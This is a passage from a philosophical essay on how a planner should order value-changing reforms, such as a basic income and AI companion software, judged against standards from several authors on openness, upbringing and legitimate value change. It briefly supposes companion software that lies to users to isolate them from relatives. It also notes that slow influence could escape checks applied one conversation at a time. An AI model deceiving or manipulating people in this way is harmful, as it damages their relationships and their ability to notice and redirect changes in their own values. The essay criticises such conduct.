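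Kniess can accept much of this. He needs goods that people with different aims could justify to one another, even if those goods don't help every way of life equally. Health is easier to justify in this way than wealth, because a monk who has given up money still needs working lungs. The planner could also add goods that people can use only together, such as shared free time, although a longer list of goods means more conflicts among them.

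Those conflicts are the main limit on the proposal. Kniess notes that labour law encourages a taste for consumption on one side of the Atlantic and for leisure on the other, and it is rational to want both. The list can't determine how much of one good to give up for another, so he leaves that to democratic debate. Voters therefore have fewer options to choose from, but they still choose using whatever values they hold by then.

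### Keeping options open

Another approach is to make the reversible changes first and put expiry dates on the rest. Suppose companions are equally likely to turn out well, which people would value at 10, or badly, which they would value at −20. Introducing them irreversibly today is worth −5 on average. If ten more years of research would reveal the outcome, people could wait and introduce companions only if they would turn out well. Waiting is worth 5 on average, minus what is lost by the delay. An advocate of openness would therefore oppose introducing companions first under a fifty-year contract when the income could come first under a law that parliament can repeal.

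In *Better Futures*, MacAskill (2025) recommends explicitly temporary commitments where people don't yet know enough to decide well. His examples include what rights AI systems should have and who may use resources in space. He cites as a precedent Intelsat, the international body that ran the first global communications satellite network. Its members began with interim agreements in 1964 and replaced them with definitive ones in 1973. MacAskill says the temporary terms helped persuade countries other than the United States to join.

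He calls his broader aim "viatopia", a state from which society can guide itself towards a near-best future without yet knowing what that future would be. It would probably be a society at little risk of catastrophe, where many moral views can flourish and people make major decisions reflectively. He thinks it would be a great mistake to commit now to one vision of the future. Kanwal and Tran similarly propose that when people's preferences are uncertain or unstable, an AI system should favour actions that preserve their future options, including their ability to change their minds.

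The idea of expiring laws is much older. In 1789, Thomas Jefferson suggested to James Madison that every law should lapse after 19 years, because by then most of the adults alive when it passed would be dead. Madison replied that violent struggles over property would break out as each expiry date approached. MacAskill similarly worries that people might spend huge resources competing for influence when a commitment comes up for renewal.

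Expiry dates also aren't neutral between a reform's supporters and its opponents. If two chambers of parliament must agree before anything passes, one chamber that opposes the reform can end a temporary law by refusing to renew it, but it can't repeal a permanent law on its own.

Openness also favours some values over others. A law that made every marriage lapse after five years unless the couple renewed it would keep everybody's options open, but it would take away the permanence that people who want to make a lifelong vow are looking for. In the income example, openness favours one side of the question at stake. Family-minded people might want to rely on the income to build a house for three generations, and a law that could lapse in ten years gives them reason not to. People who prize individual choice lose less, because they were planning to keep their arrangements flexible anyway.

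Openness could apply only to the state, so that the income law can expire without ending anyone's marriage. This helps, but private commitments often depend on public ones, as the house does. MacAskill's narrower case for keeping open the decisions that people don't yet have the wisdom to make seems easier to defend than a general preference for keeping everything provisional.

If the reversible changes go first, the irreversible ones come last, and in the model of pulls the last changes have the most effect on people's final values. The rule is meant to keep the future open, but it would, at least for a while, give the most influence to the changes that are hardest to undo.

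A change can also be easy to reverse in law but hard to reverse in practice. Parliament could quickly ban companions, but a public that has come to love them won't ask for a ban. A planner judging whether a reform is reversible therefore has to estimate whether people who have lived with it would still be willing to give it up.

### The comparison with upbringing

Parents can't avoid influencing what their children come to value. A home without religion influences a child as surely as a devout one does. But few people conclude that parents may therefore do whatever they like, so philosophers of childhood have had to work out limits on this influence.

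The philosopher Joel Feinberg argued in "The Child's Right to an Open Future" (1980) that children have some rights that adults must hold in trust for them. A six-year-old can't exercise the right to choose a career, but adults can violate it by closing off careers before the child is old enough to choose. Feinberg discussed a 1972 case in which the US Supreme Court let Amish parents end their children's schooling after the eighth grade. He argued that an education that prepares a child for only one way of life closes off the others. By the same reasoning, a planner should not put companions into nurseries before anyone knows whether children who grow up with them can make friends with people.

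Matthew Clayton sets a stricter limit in *Justice and Legitimacy in Upbringing* (2006). He holds parents to a standard much like the one Rawls set for the state, because they too exercise power over someone who hasn't consented to it. They may guide a child by ideals that people with many different outlooks can accept, such as fairness, but they should not enrol the child in a religion, even if the child will be free to leave it later. Feinberg is mainly concerned with the choices a child has on growing up, while Clayton is also concerned with how parents treat the child before then. Clayton's limit would count against putting the income first on the grounds that family life is the better life, even if the children could easily choose otherwise at eighteen.

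Both limits are hard to apply. Parents can't leave every option open, because professional violinists usually have to start young, and the hours of practice take time from other activities. Feinberg's right is more plausible if it requires a reasonable range of options and the ability to choose among them. Clayton's critics can say that parents who hide their deepest convictions have little family life left to share. But parents can practise a religion in front of a child without trying to recruit the child to it, much as a planner can foresee an effect on values without aiming at it.

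Comparing a planner to a parent supports the planner less than it may seem to. A child would die without someone to bring it up, but adults don't need this care. They already have values and can say no, so a planner that steers them overrides judgements they have made, while a parent mostly acts before the child has made any. Parental authority also ends at a known age, after which the child can move out and argue back, but there is no age at which people leave the authority of a society's planner.

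There are also many parents, and they raise their children differently. A child from a strict home sits in class beside children from lax ones, and one family's mistakes don't become everybody's. A national planner's ordering applies to the whole country, so people there don't grow up beside others raised under a different one. Parents have also seen many children grow up, so they have some idea of what a good upbringing leads to. A planner introducing companions has never seen a society that grew up with them.

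Children also live under every ordering, and the limits on upbringing apply directly to them. A planner with good grounds for letting adults buy companions next year might still have to keep companions out of primary schools for much longer.

### How the change in values comes about

Some writers judge a change in values by the process that produced it. In *The Value Change Problem*, a series of posts, Nora Ammann argues that AI systems should neither cause illegitimate changes in people's values nor prevent legitimate ones. A planner that held everybody at 0.5 to avoid influencing them would be at fault on the second count if people were already changing their own minds.

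Ammann provisionally measures the legitimacy of a change in values by how far people direct it themselves and can slow, stop or redirect it. In one of her examples, a man who fell asleep at a jazz concert suspects he is missing something, listens attentively for several weeks and comes to love the music. A woman comes to love jazz because she has joined a cult that venerates it and subjects its members to drugs and psychological pressure. They end up with the same taste, but most people would object only to the cult. A third person picks up the taste from a stream of recommended videos, which Ammann finds neither clearly legitimate nor clearly illegitimate. Many effects of an ordering would probably resemble this third case, since people who go along with a sequence of reforms neither choose the resulting change in their values nor are forced into it.

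Fabian and Dold call a preference "agentic" if a person has developed it by choosing, noticing how the choice feels and how other people respond, thinking it over and choosing again. In their example, a would-be astronaut joins a gymnastics club and takes a course in astrochemistry. If she loves the chemistry but keeps skipping gymnastics, and isn't upset about skipping it, she may find that a research job on the ground suits her better. Their seven signs of an agentic preference include that it fits into the person's larger goals, brings few surprises or regrets, and takes little willpower to act on. People often have agentic preferences about what music to listen to, but school-leavers rarely have them about which degree to choose.

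A country's choice between two orders is much more like the school-leaver's, because nobody can make it repeatedly. Fabian and Dold also admit that their model is very individualistic. The model is more useful for choices within a sequence. Someone who works fifty hours a week and buys a software companion has had little chance to find out how else they might spend an evening. The income would give them time to try joining a choir or seeing relatives as well as using the software, which is a reason to introduce the income first. A planner could also require firms to let people return a companion after a month.

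But people who had companions first might develop equally settled preferences for them. After ten years, they would reach for the companion every evening without effort or regret, as Fabian and Dold's signs require. Fabian and Dold could reply that preferences formed in this way should also meet people's basic psychological needs, including the need to feel loved and to belong. That requirement would rule out a companion that only distracts people from loneliness, but it is less clear whether it would rule out one that really makes them feel loved.

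One of Kanwal and Tran's limits, "bounded influence", comes closer to a calculation. It caps how far a system may move people's preferences from a baseline, both at any one time and in total. In the example of the two pulls, the weight on family goes to 0.7 and then 0.42 if the income comes first, and to 0.3 and then 0.58 if companions come first. For each of three possible baselines, the table adds the weight's distance from the baseline after the first change to its distance after the second.

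| What would happen without the planner | Total distance, income first | Total distance, companions first |
|---|---|---|
| Neither change comes, and the weight stays at 0.5 | 0.28 | 0.28 |
| Only companions come, and the weight stays at 0.3 | 0.52 | 0.28 |
| Only the income comes, and the weight stays at 0.7 | 0.28 | 0.52 |

If the cap on total influence is 0.4, both orders pass under the first baseline, but only one passes under each of the others, and which one depends on the baseline. Kanwal and Tran leave the choice of baseline open. They say it depends on context, and that the right comparison for an AI tutor, for example, might be a human tutor. They also accept that comparing against what would happen without intervention is not enough when people's existing preferences reflect discrimination or addiction.

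Another of their limits, "epistemic integrity", forbids a system from making people's factual beliefs less accurate where those beliefs affect what they want. A planner that knew companions couldn't feel affection would break this limit by letting people think they could. The limit covers only errors of fact, so it doesn't apply to someone who knows exactly what a companion is and prefers it to their brother.

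Companion software that lies to its users to keep them away from their relatives fails all of these standards. The standards give different results for large changes that people direct themselves. Suppose the income gives a man time to spend with his grandchildren, and over several years he deliberately remakes his life around them. This change does well by Ammann's measure, but a strict cap on influence could rule out the policy that made it possible. A slow drift that nobody notices could stay under the cap but fail Ammann's measure, because people can't redirect a change they are unaware of.

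Slow drift is also hard to detect one conversation at a time. *Who's in Charge?* doesn't count helping a user put into words a value they already held as distortion, and it counts a change only if it can be traced to the AI system's influence within that interaction. These rules are sensible for grading conversations, but a planner could influence a country for twenty years without any single conversation failing such a check.

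### The income and the companions, judged by all of these standards

Some orderings fail on every count, and people can object to them without settling any of the disputes above. For example, a planner might secretly put companions first under permanent contracts, give them to toddlers, and misinform people about what the software feels, all while expecting people's health to suffer.

The case is harder when the planner behaves well. Suppose it has published its reasons and its forecasts for both orders, and after a long debate 55 per cent of voters choose companions first. The income law would lapse after ten years unless parliament renewed it, but companions would be hard to withdraw once people had grown attached to them. The planner forecasts that people would live six months longer if the income came first.

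| Standard | Order it favours | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Publicity | Neither | The planner has stated its grounds for both |
| Public authority | Companions first | A majority chose it after open debate |
| Goods useful whatever people value | Income first | People would live longer |
| Keeping options open | Income first | The income is easier to undo |
| Limits on upbringing | Income first, unless only adults can have companions | Children can't yet choose for themselves |
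| Quality of the process | Probably income first | People would have time to try alternatives, though a cap on influence could favour either order |

Counting rows would be a poor way to decide, because the standards overlap and some matter more than others. Kniess's scheme suggests letting the useful goods set limits and voters choose freely within them. Six months of life is a real loss, but people accept risks of that size for things they want, and a planner that overruled a clear vote to prevent that loss would be claiming a great deal of authority. Most people would probably think differently if the forecast loss were ten years.

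The planner could also keep the voters' order but change its terms, for example by licensing companions for five years at a time, for adults only, with a month's right of return. Firms would invest less and some parents would resent the age limit, but the change would be easier to undo and would not include children. When the first licences expire, the people deciding whether to renew them will have lived with companions for five years, which may have changed their views. Parliament could therefore agree before the first sale, while there are still as many opponents as at the start, what evidence of harm would end the scheme.
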